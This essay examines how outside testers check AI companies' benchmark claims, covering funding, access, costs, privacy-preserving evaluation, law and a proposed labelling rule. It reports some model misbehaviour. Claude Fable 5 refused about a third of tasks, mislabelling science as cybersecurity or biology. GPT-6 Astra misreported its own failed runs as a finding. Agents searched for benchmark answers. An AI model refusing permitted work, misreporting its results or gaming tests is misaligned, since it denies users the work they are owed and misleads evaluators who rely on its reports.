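Most outside testers get the same access as any paying customer. They send questions to the developer's servers and collect the answers. Besides those already mentioned, the main testers are Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work; METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete; the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by researchers at Princeton; MLPerf, an industry contest for the speed of AI hardware; and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI.

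| Tester | Who pays | Access | Hidden questions | Can the developer block publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | donors, including AI companies | as a customer, sometimes before launch | yes | no, but scores of models that never launch can stay private |
| Epoch AI | mostly foundations, some commissions | mostly as a customer | on some benchmarks | not for models on sale |
| Artificial Analysis | business customers | as a customer, sometimes before launch | on some benchmarks | not for models on sale |
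| Vals AI | investors, businesses, AI companies | as a customer, sometimes before launch | on its own benchmarks | no published veto |
| METR | donors | sometimes weeks before launch | mostly | has sometimes had to approve the text |
| HAL | research grants | as a customer | no | no |
| MLPerf | member companies | companies test their own machines | no | can withdraw its result before publication |
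| AISI | UK government | often before launch, by agreement | on its own tests | terms mostly unpublished |
| CAISI | US government | by agreement, or by downloading open models | on some benchmarks | not for open models, otherwise unpublished |

ARC Prize has the most detailed public rules. It promises not to withhold, edit or delay a result at a sponsor's request, and staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. When ARC Prize introduced its programme of verified scores, it also announced that five AI companies had become donors, and it recruited a panel of academics to audit its methods, though not every result. The rules still leave a gap, because ARC Prize publishes an unreleased model's score within 30 days of the model's launch. A company that dislikes a score may therefore be able to keep it unpublished by never launching the model.

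METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its 2025 report on GPT-5. This was a condition of having about four weeks with the model before launch, because OpenAI had shared confidential information with METR. Readers of such a report can't tell whether anything is missing. Testers who wait until launch avoid this problem, but their results come out after the headlines.

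In 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could do without permission because anyone can download them. It found that the models lagged behind American ones, and the US Commerce Secretary presented the report as proof that American AI dominates. Governments, like companies, can have an interest in a result. Even so, according to ARC Prize, the White House has given CAISI, NIST and two other agencies the job of leading the science of AI evaluation.

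In MLPerf, companies measure their own hardware and submit their code and logs, which competitors then have several weeks to examine and challenge. Everyone's results appear on the same day. A company that quotes a result that hasn't gone through this review has to label it as unverified. Nvidia's rivals have the expertise to find a flaw in Nvidia's submission and a strong motive to look, much like the two teams at the Large Hadron Collider. But MLPerf measures speed, and companies are probably more willing to show rivals how they timed a computer than how they prompted their best model.

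### Paying the examiner

Vals AI is a commercial tester with financial ties to companies it tests. The research firm Sacra reports that it sells to AI developers as well as to businesses choosing a model. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* nevertheless presents it as an independent layer between AI developers and their customers, and 8VC, an investor, stresses in *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* that it has no model to sell.

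Another investor in Vals AI is a16z, a venture capital firm that also led early funding rounds for Mistral and Thinking Machines, whose models Vals AI ranks. In October 2026 those models were near the bottom of Vals AI's main index, so there is no sign of favouritism towards them.

Vals AI divides the questions on most of its own benchmarks into three sets. It publishes one as a sample, licenses a larger one to companies for their own tests, and keeps secret the one that determines its published scores. It also supplies statistical evidence that scores on the licensed questions correlate with scores on the secret ones. A developer can therefore use the licensed questions to find real weaknesses, but a developer that tunes its model to them can also expect a higher score on the secret questions, even if the model gets no better at the job being tested.

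Nonprofits have similar ties. Epoch AI discloses its partnership with OpenAI and says it is neutral on whether AI progress is good, since some of its projects may speed AI up and others may slow it down. No large tester is fully independent of the industry, and even one that refuses all payment usually needs the developer's servers.

### Keeping the questions secret

Testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's server, which reveals them to the developer. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize foundation's technical report, therefore distinguishes two hidden sets of 120 tasks each in ARC-AGI-2. It calls one "semi-private" because testers have exposed it to commercial services and some of it may have leaked. The other has never left the foundation's control, so the foundation can't use it to test closed models.

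ARC Prize asks developers to agree not to retain the questions, and replaces its benchmark roughly once a year. It also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks, since a model that has memorized the public ones should do better on them. When outsiders submit systems for verification, it accepts a gap between the two scores of up to 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and up to 15 on ARC-AGI-3. A system could get a fair amount of help from memorization on ARC-AGI-3 and still pass this check.

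*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's safety policy required the company to retain what users sent. The organizers of another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, did test the model, which refused about 35% of the tasks. It labelled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and passed them to an older model partway through. Only a separate log showed this, so a less careful tester would have reported the two models' combined score as Claude Fable 5's. The organizers noticed and published one comparison without the affected tasks and another with them.

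Secret test questions also become less useful as models improve. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their maximum within two years. They want governments and foundations to pay for held-out tests outside the AI companies, and favour benchmarks that get new questions every month. They list their employer, the think tank RAND, among the organizations that do such work. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft under the direction of human researchers, who checked the facts.

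### What a full test costs

In early 2025 Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 to run OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks, compared with $109 for the older GPT-4o, which did not reason at length before answering. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* warned that rising costs would leave fewer laboratories able to check developers' results.

Testing costs kept rising. ARC Prize's published tests of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,332 and $49,791 per run at retail prices. The twelve runs in its table, which cover six effort levels and two harnesses, total about $358,500. All twelve exceed the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's own testing policy. ARC Prize accepts free computing credits from AI companies, which may be how it covered the cost of these runs. If so, its testing depends on donations from the companies it tests.

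High costs also discourage repetition. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 35.2% with reasoning switched off, although more reasoning would normally be expected to raise the score. A little reasoning may hurt performance, or one of the runs may have been unlucky. Bjarnason and colleagues recommended nine runs to detect a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified. That many runs of Astra would cost about $235,000 for the maximum-effort setting alone.

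Other tests are much cheaper. HAL's founders spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per attempt. On Vals AI's index, the four leading models cost between $15.68 and $32.14 per test. ARC Prize's bill is trivial for OpenAI but large for a university department. Outside testing of the most expensive models is therefore likely to remain with governments, well-funded nonprofits and companies that can sell the results.

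### When testers err or disagree

Outside testers also make mistakes. HAL's researchers read the records of their agents' attempts and found that one of the harnesses they had used contained answers from the benchmark, so they removed its results. They also found agents searching the internet for the benchmark instead of solving the task. They could find these problems because they had kept a record of every step of every attempt, rather than only the final scores.

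OpenAI's complaint about ARC Prize's harness was partly about an error by the tester. OpenAI said the harness discarded the model's reasoning and also deleted the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol no longer had a record of some moves it had already made. The complaint had merit, and OpenAI supported it publicly with an experiment others could repeat. Even with OpenAI's settings, Sol scored about 10 points below the 48% that OpenAI estimated the average human tester would score on the same public games.

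Independent testing can still produce misleading scores, because some of the benchmarks that outsiders run are flawed. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had reviewed another batch of benchmarks and rated one as verified and three as flawed. Four more did not come with enough information to judge.

Vals AI calculates the standard error of its benchmark scores in two ways. It runs some benchmarks once and uses the spread across questions, and it runs others three times and uses the spread across runs. The second method leaves out the variation due to which questions are in the test, so a narrower error bar on one benchmark than on another may not mean that the score is more reliable.

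Competent testers can also disagree about which model is best. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were on sale at the same time, and four outside measures ranked them as follows:

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 166 | 164 |
| Artificial Analysis's index | 61 | 66 |
| Vals AI's index | 63.1% | 65.8% |
| Epoch AI's own office tasks | 65% | 65% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each index contains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's index by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. An index with more programming would favour Fable. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* covers subjects including finance and software, and ranks Anthropic's cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 ahead of both models.

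Epoch AI estimates all the scores on its index together, so new results can change the score of an old model. By 23 October Fable 5.1's score was 166, 2 points higher than in Lee's comparison, although Anthropic had not announced a new version under that name. A lead of 2 points is therefore too small to mean much.

### Close on the index, far apart at work

Epoch AI has also tested six models on its own staff's work, with tasks such as designing a graphic, analysing data and planning a research project (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It graded the output against the requirements it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand over the task.

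The two leaders met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because they would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. An automated grader that checked only whether the report had a finding, a method and a chart might have passed it.

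*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers the next versions. The two models were nearly level at the top of Epoch AI's index, but on the office tasks Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Someone choosing between them for this kind of work would have learned almost nothing from the index. Neither model met the standard for an employee on any task.

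The 17-point gap is uncertain because there were only about eleven tasks. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be about 6 points, and the gap would be nearly three standard errors. If the standard deviation were 30 points, the standard error would be about 9 points, and chance could plausibly explain the gap. The result also depends on the preferences of the graders, who know what Epoch AI likes in a chart. Another employer might like something else.

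A different test of professional work, published in the same month, gave the opposite ranking. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. They called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. Both results could be right if the models have different strengths, as the split between mathematics and programming suggests, but together they make it hard to argue that one score can show which model is better at "real work".

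### What proof checking achieves

A mathematical proof written in Lean doesn't need a trusted tester. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a short list of basic assumptions. Anyone who distrusts the kernel can run a second checker that other people wrote.

People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem, which is harder in some subjects than others. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model wrote a machine-checkable proof of it in 30 hours. Anyone with the file can check the proof, but readers have to trust Anthropic that it took 30 hours.

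The Yang–Mills problem asks whether the equations behind the forces in the atomic nucleus define a consistent quantum theory in which every particle has at least some minimum mass. Just stating this in Lean requires long definitions, and a subtle mistake in one of them could turn a famous problem into an easy one. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI produced a proof in 2026 and physicists affirmed the Lean version. OpenAI chose the physicists, and as of mid-November it had not released the 1,147-page written proof. The choice of reviewers matters much less than it would for an ordinary paper, because they had to vouch only for the statement, not for a thousand pages of argument.

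Few other claims about AI can be checked in this way. Lean needs an exact definition of success, and nobody has one for good legal advice or a clear chart. Engineers can prove that a program meets a specification, but someone first has to write one that captures what the users want. A few other results are easy to verify once found. Anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a third, and a tester can see whether an attack on a computer gains access.

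Unlike a proof, which stays correct no matter how the author found it, a benchmark score is a claim about how often a system succeeds, and the system is usually secret. One correct proof shows only that a model succeeded at least once, perhaps after thousands of failures that the company did not mention.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

Closed models create a conflict that ordinary testing cannot fully resolve. The developer wants to hide the model, and the tester wants to hide the questions, but somebody has to put the two together. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) defines the problem with sets. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it needs to know, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

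P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty

The tester and the company each need information that the other wants to hide, and this can include assurances. For example, a tester may not need to see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), but does need to be sure that the model being tested is the one the company is selling.

One proposed solution is a sealed area inside a computer chip, which even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

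1. The developer and the tester agree on the test program, and both can inspect it.
2. The developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, each encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the model and of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters either one.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the score.
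5. The chip signs the score and the fingerprints with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and anyone can check the signature.

Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a working prototype in 2025 and ran ordinary benchmarks on a small Llama model inside it. Its security depends on the chip, and later that year other researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has when testing in its own data centre, so the test would have to run on a computer that neither side controls.

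Zero-knowledge proofs are an alternative that does not depend on trusting hardware. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model, runs the model, and produces a short mathematical proof that the answers came from a model with that fingerprint. The tester can verify the proof quickly without learning anything about the weights. But the developer still sees the test questions, because it runs the model itself.

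Cryptographic proof of a model's output is also slow to produce. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one short run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would take about two days. The leading models are many times larger and may write tens of thousands of words before they answer, so proving their full scores is not practical with this method.

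A statistical test takes fewer resources but is a weaker check. A tester can ask two services the same questions many times and measure whether the answers come from the same distribution. Irena Gao and colleagues used this method in 2024 to test 31 commercial services that claimed to offer Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the originals. They could make the comparison only because Meta had published the original models.

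Fingerprints would mainly help with the result claim and the product claim. If OpenAI had published one for the o3 it showed in December 2024 and another for the o3 it sold in April 2025, outsiders would have known on the day of the April release that the two differed, without waiting for OpenAI to confirm it. They would not have known whether the difference mattered, because even a harmless change to the weights produces a new fingerprint. A valid signature also does not show whether a model saw the test questions during training.

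## Ways to require replication, and the objections to them

Outside testers have workable methods, but they can't make a company give them a model before launch or wait for their results. Only someone who controls something the company wants, such as a place on a leaderboard, a contract or permission to sell, can require either.

### Benchmark owners, publishers and buyers

The computer industry has had a benchmark owner with this kind of power. In the 1980s, makers of database systems advertised speeds they had measured themselves under conditions they chose. Several of them founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988. The council wrote common tests, required an approved auditor to check each result before a company published it, and gave rivals 60 days to challenge it. In August 2009, Oracle advertised in The Wall Street Journal that its system beat IBM's on the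 council's main test, although it had not submitted a result. The council fined Oracle $10,000 and told it to withdraw the advertisement.

Oracle published an audited result in October that did beat IBM's, so the rule had delayed a true claim by about six weeks. That is a real but modest drawback. The fine was trivial for Oracle, and the rule worked mainly because database customers expected audited results and the council owned the test's name.

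The owner of an AI benchmark could likewise register its name and let companies advertise only scores that an outsider had checked. But most popular AI benchmarks are free to use, and a company that dislikes one owner's terms can advertise its score on a different benchmark. Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks in a single year's announcements. Some owners are also in no position to set terms, because they announce scores themselves. OpenAI owned the core problems of FrontierMath when it announced o3's score on it.

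Journals and conferences can set conditions for publication, as medical journals did with trial registration. Since 1969, the New England Journal of Medicine has also refused most findings that the researchers had already released to the press. A similar rule would have little effect on an AI launch, because the company doesn't need to publish in a journal. The release reports that Türkoğlu examined were all preprints, which researchers post without peer review. Journals could still require academics who quote a company's score to say who measured it.

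News editors could do the same for their reporters. The Associated Press already tells its journalists to say who conducted an opinion poll, who paid for it and how large the margin of error is. For an AI score, a phrase such as "in the company's own test" would be a good start. Adding it doesn't delay the story, and the experiment with health press releases suggests that careful wording need not reduce coverage. Editors have less power to make companies submit to outside tests. An outlet that refuses to report unchecked scores may lose the story to a competitor, and the company can always publish on its own website.

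Large buyers have more power, because a bank or a government agency can write an advertised score into its contract, test the delivered version on its own tasks and withhold payment if the model falls short. This tests the product claim directly. But a private buyer has little reason to publish what it finds, and a small firm on a monthly subscription has to accept the standard terms. Government agencies could do the most good by making publication a condition of the contract.

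### Advertising and securities law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an objective advertising claim as deceptive if the advertiser lacked a reasonable basis before making it. An advertiser who says that tests prove the claim must have those tests. This rule covers marketing claims about AI capability, including ordinary benchmark scores.

The FTC has already acted against an accuracy claim much like a headline benchmark score. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general text. Workado had developed the tool for academic writing. The company settled, and the FTC's order forbids it to make such claims without reliable evidence.

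However, the evidence can come from the advertiser's own test. The FTC has sometimes demanded more for health claims. It ordered POM Wonderful, a maker of pomegranate juice, to have two randomized trials before claiming that its products treated or prevented disease. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted a requirement of one trial but held that the FTC had not justified the second, because the US Constitution gives advertising some protection as speech. A rule that made AI companies withhold their scores until someone replicated them would probably face the same challenge. It would be much easier to defend a requirement that they state who did the measuring.

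The FTC's best case against an AI company would probably be that it advertised a score without making clear that customers can't buy the tested version. That misleads customers about what they will get, even if the score is accurate. A phrase like "the AGI era" is probably too vague for the FTC to prove false. The penalties are also weak at first, because the FTC usually can't fine a company until it repeats something the FTC has ordered it to stop.

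Competitors can also sue over false advertising. AI companies have the expertise to find faults in each other's scores and the money to sue. They may hesitate because each publishes scores that a rival could attack in return.

When a company raises money, US securities law forbids false statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. Investors who buy newly listed shares can sue over a false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not.

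This gives AI companies that sell shares a reason to be careful about what they put in their filings, but it does not require them to have anyone else test their models. A single benchmark score also might not matter enough to investors to support a case, especially if the company is about to replace the model.

### AI safety law

Laws on AI safety come closest to requiring outside tests, but they address catastrophic risks rather than marketing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Its central section, Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, requires these companies to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their tests for catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside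 evaluators were involved, but a company that used none can comply by saying so.

The same law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (California, 2025). A high score in mathematics has no direct bearing on that. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only those about catastrophic risk or, for the large companies, about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

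Hacking claims are different because a model's ability to break into computers is both a selling point and a danger. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra both arguably concern catastrophic risk. If either had been knowingly false, California could have had a case, even though the company would have exaggerated the danger instead of hiding it.

California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so smaller ones appear to face no fine under it for a false statement.

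A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own safety framework, but it writes that framework itself. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. These criteria are demanding for a young industry, but in many of their commitments the companies said only that they "may consider" an action, which is almost impossible to violate.

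In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check them. They think the state needs more capacity for evaluation. California took a step in that direction in September, when the governor signed two bills (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). One sets criteria for independent verification organizations, which can assess models as well as whole systems (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits. These audits examine the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so rerunning a mathematics benchmark would normally fall outside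 the definition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same $500 million threshold as in California, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm Davis Polk says the act requires companies to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

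The department might use that power to ask for more detail about safety tests, but it is unlikely to use it for ordinary benchmark scores, because Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts RAISE, which targets catastrophic harm, with state laws on consumer deception. State laws also may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

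Massachusetts may go further than either state. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the state Senate has passed a provision requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill lacks it, and the bill lapses if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January.

The European Union's AI Act has similar limits but much larger penalties. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) summarize its requirements in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. Every developer of a general-purpose model must provide technical documentation. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act ties to more than 10²⁵ training operations or a decision by the European Commission, the developer must also evaluate it, test it against attacks and report serious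 incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, companies are expected to bring in qualified independent evaluators for systemic-risk tests, with exceptions such as when a company has searched properly and found none. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes making outside testing a condition of release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for US legislation, including mandatory testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the details: government agencies or testers they license would examine each frontier model for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security, and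 the government could block a model's release or its use inside the company. Amodei argues that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one careless company is enough to put the public at risk.

A licensed tester that could stop a release would have power over AI companies similar to the FDA's power over drug companies. Embedded evaluators would help because, with access like an employee's, they might see the checkpoints and unreported runs that outsiders don't see. But their job would be to examine safety practices, and the five principles don't require anyone to check a programming score.

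An earlier plan, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have an independent evaluator publish a review of a company's evaluations and risk reports, with penalties tied to global revenue. Such a review may find poor methods, but it is a replication only if the reviewer also runs the tests.

Neither plan is law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that people outside Anthropic have responded coolly to Amodei's ideas. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are more supportive of regulation, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

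| Route | Whom it binds | Trigger | Penalty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark owners | users of the benchmark's name or leaderboard | submitting or advertising a score | removal, sometimes a fine | companies can pick another benchmark |
| Journals and conferences | authors | submitting a paper | rejection | a launch needs no paper |
| News editors | their own reporters | writing a story | less coverage | companies can publish directly |
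| Buyers | their suppliers | a purchase | lost payment or contract | results usually stay private |
| FTC | advertisers | an unsupported or misleading claim | an order, then fines for breaking it | the company's own test may be enough |
| Securities law | companies raising money | a false statement that matters to investors | fines and damages | no duty to test |
| SB 53 | mainly large frontier developers | release of a new or modified model | up to $1 million per violation | catastrophic risk only |
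| RAISE Act | mainly large frontier developers | disclosure duties and incidents, from 2027 | up to $1 million, then $3 million | catastrophic risk only |
| EU AI Act and code | developers of general-purpose models | placing a model on the EU market | up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | outside tests for systemic risk only |
| Amodei's proposal | frontier companies | training, internal use or release | the government could block the model | security risks only, and not law |

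### Proposals for reporting and reruns

Researchers have proposed rules that do cover ordinary capability claims, though nobody is obliged to follow them. Türkoğlu recommends seven for the reports that accompany new models:

1. Test each new component by comparing the model with and without it, or say that you did not.
2. Report more than one run, or say that there was only one.
3. Rerun rival models under one setup, and mark any scores copied from elsewhere.
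4. Make the model available to outside evaluators, and report what they find.
5. Disclose the mixture of training data, its size and the computing power used.
6. Separate new components from borrowed ones, and credit the source of each borrowed one.
7. Describe how the model's code differs from that of the most similar public model.

The study could measure compliance with the first five rules. Of the 40 reports in the study, 24 met none of these five, and no report met more than three. Most of the rules concern how a company built its model, so the third and fourth would help most with replicating headline scores.

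A company can comply with several of the rules by admitting in one sentence that it did not do the work. That makes them very easy to follow, but Türkoğlu acknowledges that a claim marked as untested looks weaker than one with no comment. A company that is the only one to adopt the rules will therefore look worse than competitors that say nothing, which is a good argument for making everyone follow them. The study contains no evidence that the rules would improve reports.

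Raza and colleagues propose random checks. Developers or evaluators would submit results with their settings and evidence, and an independent evaluator would rerun 2% of the submissions. Every organization would have at least one submission rerun in each cycle, and the remaining checks would focus on results close to a safety limit. If the result of a rerun fell outside the original's confidence interval, a governing body would settle the matter using the recorded evidence.

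Random checks are efficient because companies don't know in advance which results an outsider will rerun. But 2% is too few, because the 11 developers that Baack and colleagues studied released 139 models in 2025, and 2% of those would be about three reruns a year. Checking each developer once would take 8%.

The confidence interval is also poorly suited to judging these reruns. It allows for chance in the choice of questions, but a rerun uses the same questions, so the interval may be too wide to reveal a real difference. Reruns can't detect memorized answers either, but the framework has a separate contamination check for those. Raza and colleagues have not yet validated the framework in practice.

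Preregistration could deal with the results that companies leave out. Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in their framework for reporting evaluations, but their system relies on published documents, so they leave commitments made before a test to separate registries. A useful registration would name the model version, benchmarks, harness, compute limit and number of attempts, and commit the company to publishing every result.

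AI companies run benchmarks throughout training, so a company could easily register only the tests on which it already knows the model does well. Requiring held-out questions would make this harder. A company may object that registering its plans would reveal to rivals what it is about to launch. It could avoid this by publishing only a digital fingerprint of the plan, which hides the contents, and releasing the plan on launch day. Anyone could then confirm that the two match.

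### A rule for an imaginary launch

The following example is an illustration, and all its test results are invented. A company called Alder wants to launch a model with the headline "80% on FieldTest". FieldTest has 500 public questions, and its owner holds back a supply of similar ones. Under the rule, the score must carry one of three labels wherever Alder advertises it:

- **Developer-reported:** only Alder has measured it.
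- **Reproduced outside:** an independent tester got a matching score with the same model, questions and settings.
- **Replicated on held-out questions:** the tester also got a matching score on questions that Alder had never seen.

Three weeks before launch, Alder registers its settings and gives the tester access to the model. The tester must publish its results within two weeks after launch.

The obvious objection is that a company that waits for testers may lose customers to one that doesn't. But Alder can launch whenever it likes with the first label. If the tester misses the deadline, the label shows that the test is pending, and if Alder provides access late, the label shows that too. Three weeks seems realistic, because METR had about four weeks with GPT-5 and ARC Prize published its Astra results on launch day.

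The cost of replication depends on the benchmark. Running two sets of 500 questions five times each takes 5,000 attempts, which would cost about $10,000 at the $2 per attempt that Princeton's researchers paid. Ten runs of a test as expensive as ARC-AGI-3 would cost between $170,000 and $500,000. A sensible rule would therefore cover only the few scores in the headline and allow fewer runs of the most expensive tests, with a wider tolerance for differences in their results.

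If Alder picks and pays the tester, the tester has a reason to please Alder. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as professionals who audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them. Under this rule, companies instead pay into a common fund, which assigns a tester at random, and Alder can't veto publication.

Good evidence for this arrangement comes from a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The experiment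 changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the random assignment contributed. Under this arrangement, an AI tester would still depend on the developer for access.

Alder may object that its harness is a trade secret. It can show the harness to the tester in confidence, but it has to publish the settings readers need to interpret the score, such as the compute limit and the number of attempts. California's SB 53 already has a workable rule for the rest. A company that removes secrets from a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

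The tester then decides whether its score matches Alder's. Only a score that is too low counts as a failure, and the largest permitted shortfall is

tolerance = 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. For the reproduction, both parties use the same questions, so only the randomness between runs matters. If single runs typically vary by 1.5 points, the average of five has a standard error of 0.67 points, and the tolerance is 1.9 points. The tester measures 79.1%, and the score earns the second label.

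The choice of questions also matters in a replication. A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points, which makes the tolerance 5 points. Suppose the tester measures 71% on the held-out questions, a shortfall of 9 points. The held-out questions might be harder, so the tester also runs both sets on several older models that can't have seen either. Those models score about 2 points lower on the held-out set. That leaves 7 points unexplained, which is more than the tolerance, so the score fails.

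Alder now has five working days to point out a mistake. Companies' objections are sometimes right, as OpenAI's was when it complained that ARC Prize's harness deleted part of its model's history. If Alder finds a real fault, the tester fixes it and runs the test again. Otherwise a second tester runs the model on another 500 held-out questions and measures 72%, which settles the dispute. Alder may still advertise its 80% as "reproduced outside", but it must print the 71% and 72% next to it.

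The second test also protects companies whose claims are true. An honestly reported score has a 2.5% chance of failing a single comparison through bad luck. With three headline scores, the chance that at least one fails is 7%. Requiring two failures reduces the risk for each score to about 0.5%. The risk would be 0.06% if the two comparisons were independent, but both use Alder's original score, which may have been high by chance. A company that still fails unfairly loses a label but can continue to sell its model.

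False claims can also pass. If memorized answers had raised Alder's score by exactly 5 points, a single comparison would miss the inflation about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,100 questions in each set.

The labels apply only to the version Alder registered. They expire when Alder substantially modifies the model, which is also when SB 53 requires a new transparency report. Companies adjust their models often, so retesting after every small change would be impractical. Instead, the tester occasionally buys access as an ordinary customer and repeats the public questions. If the score has dropped by more than the tolerance, Alder must submit the current version for testing or stop using the labels.

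Small developers might not be able to afford any of this. The rule could make testing optional for companies below the $500 million revenue threshold that California and New York use, and the fund could pay for any tests they choose to have. Every company should still have to use the first label, because it costs nothing and buyers know least about the claims of obscure start-ups.

Benchmark owners and editors could introduce the labels now, and the FTC could announce that it considers a score misleading if the advertisement doesn't say who measured it. Early access is harder to obtain without a law, because a company can refuse. If Congress adopted Amodei's proposal, licensed testers would already have each frontier model before its release and could run a few headline benchmarks at little extra cost. But a company wants a high score on a benchmark it advertises and a low score on a test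 that could block its model, so testers would have to look for memorized answers on the benchmark and hidden abilities on the test.
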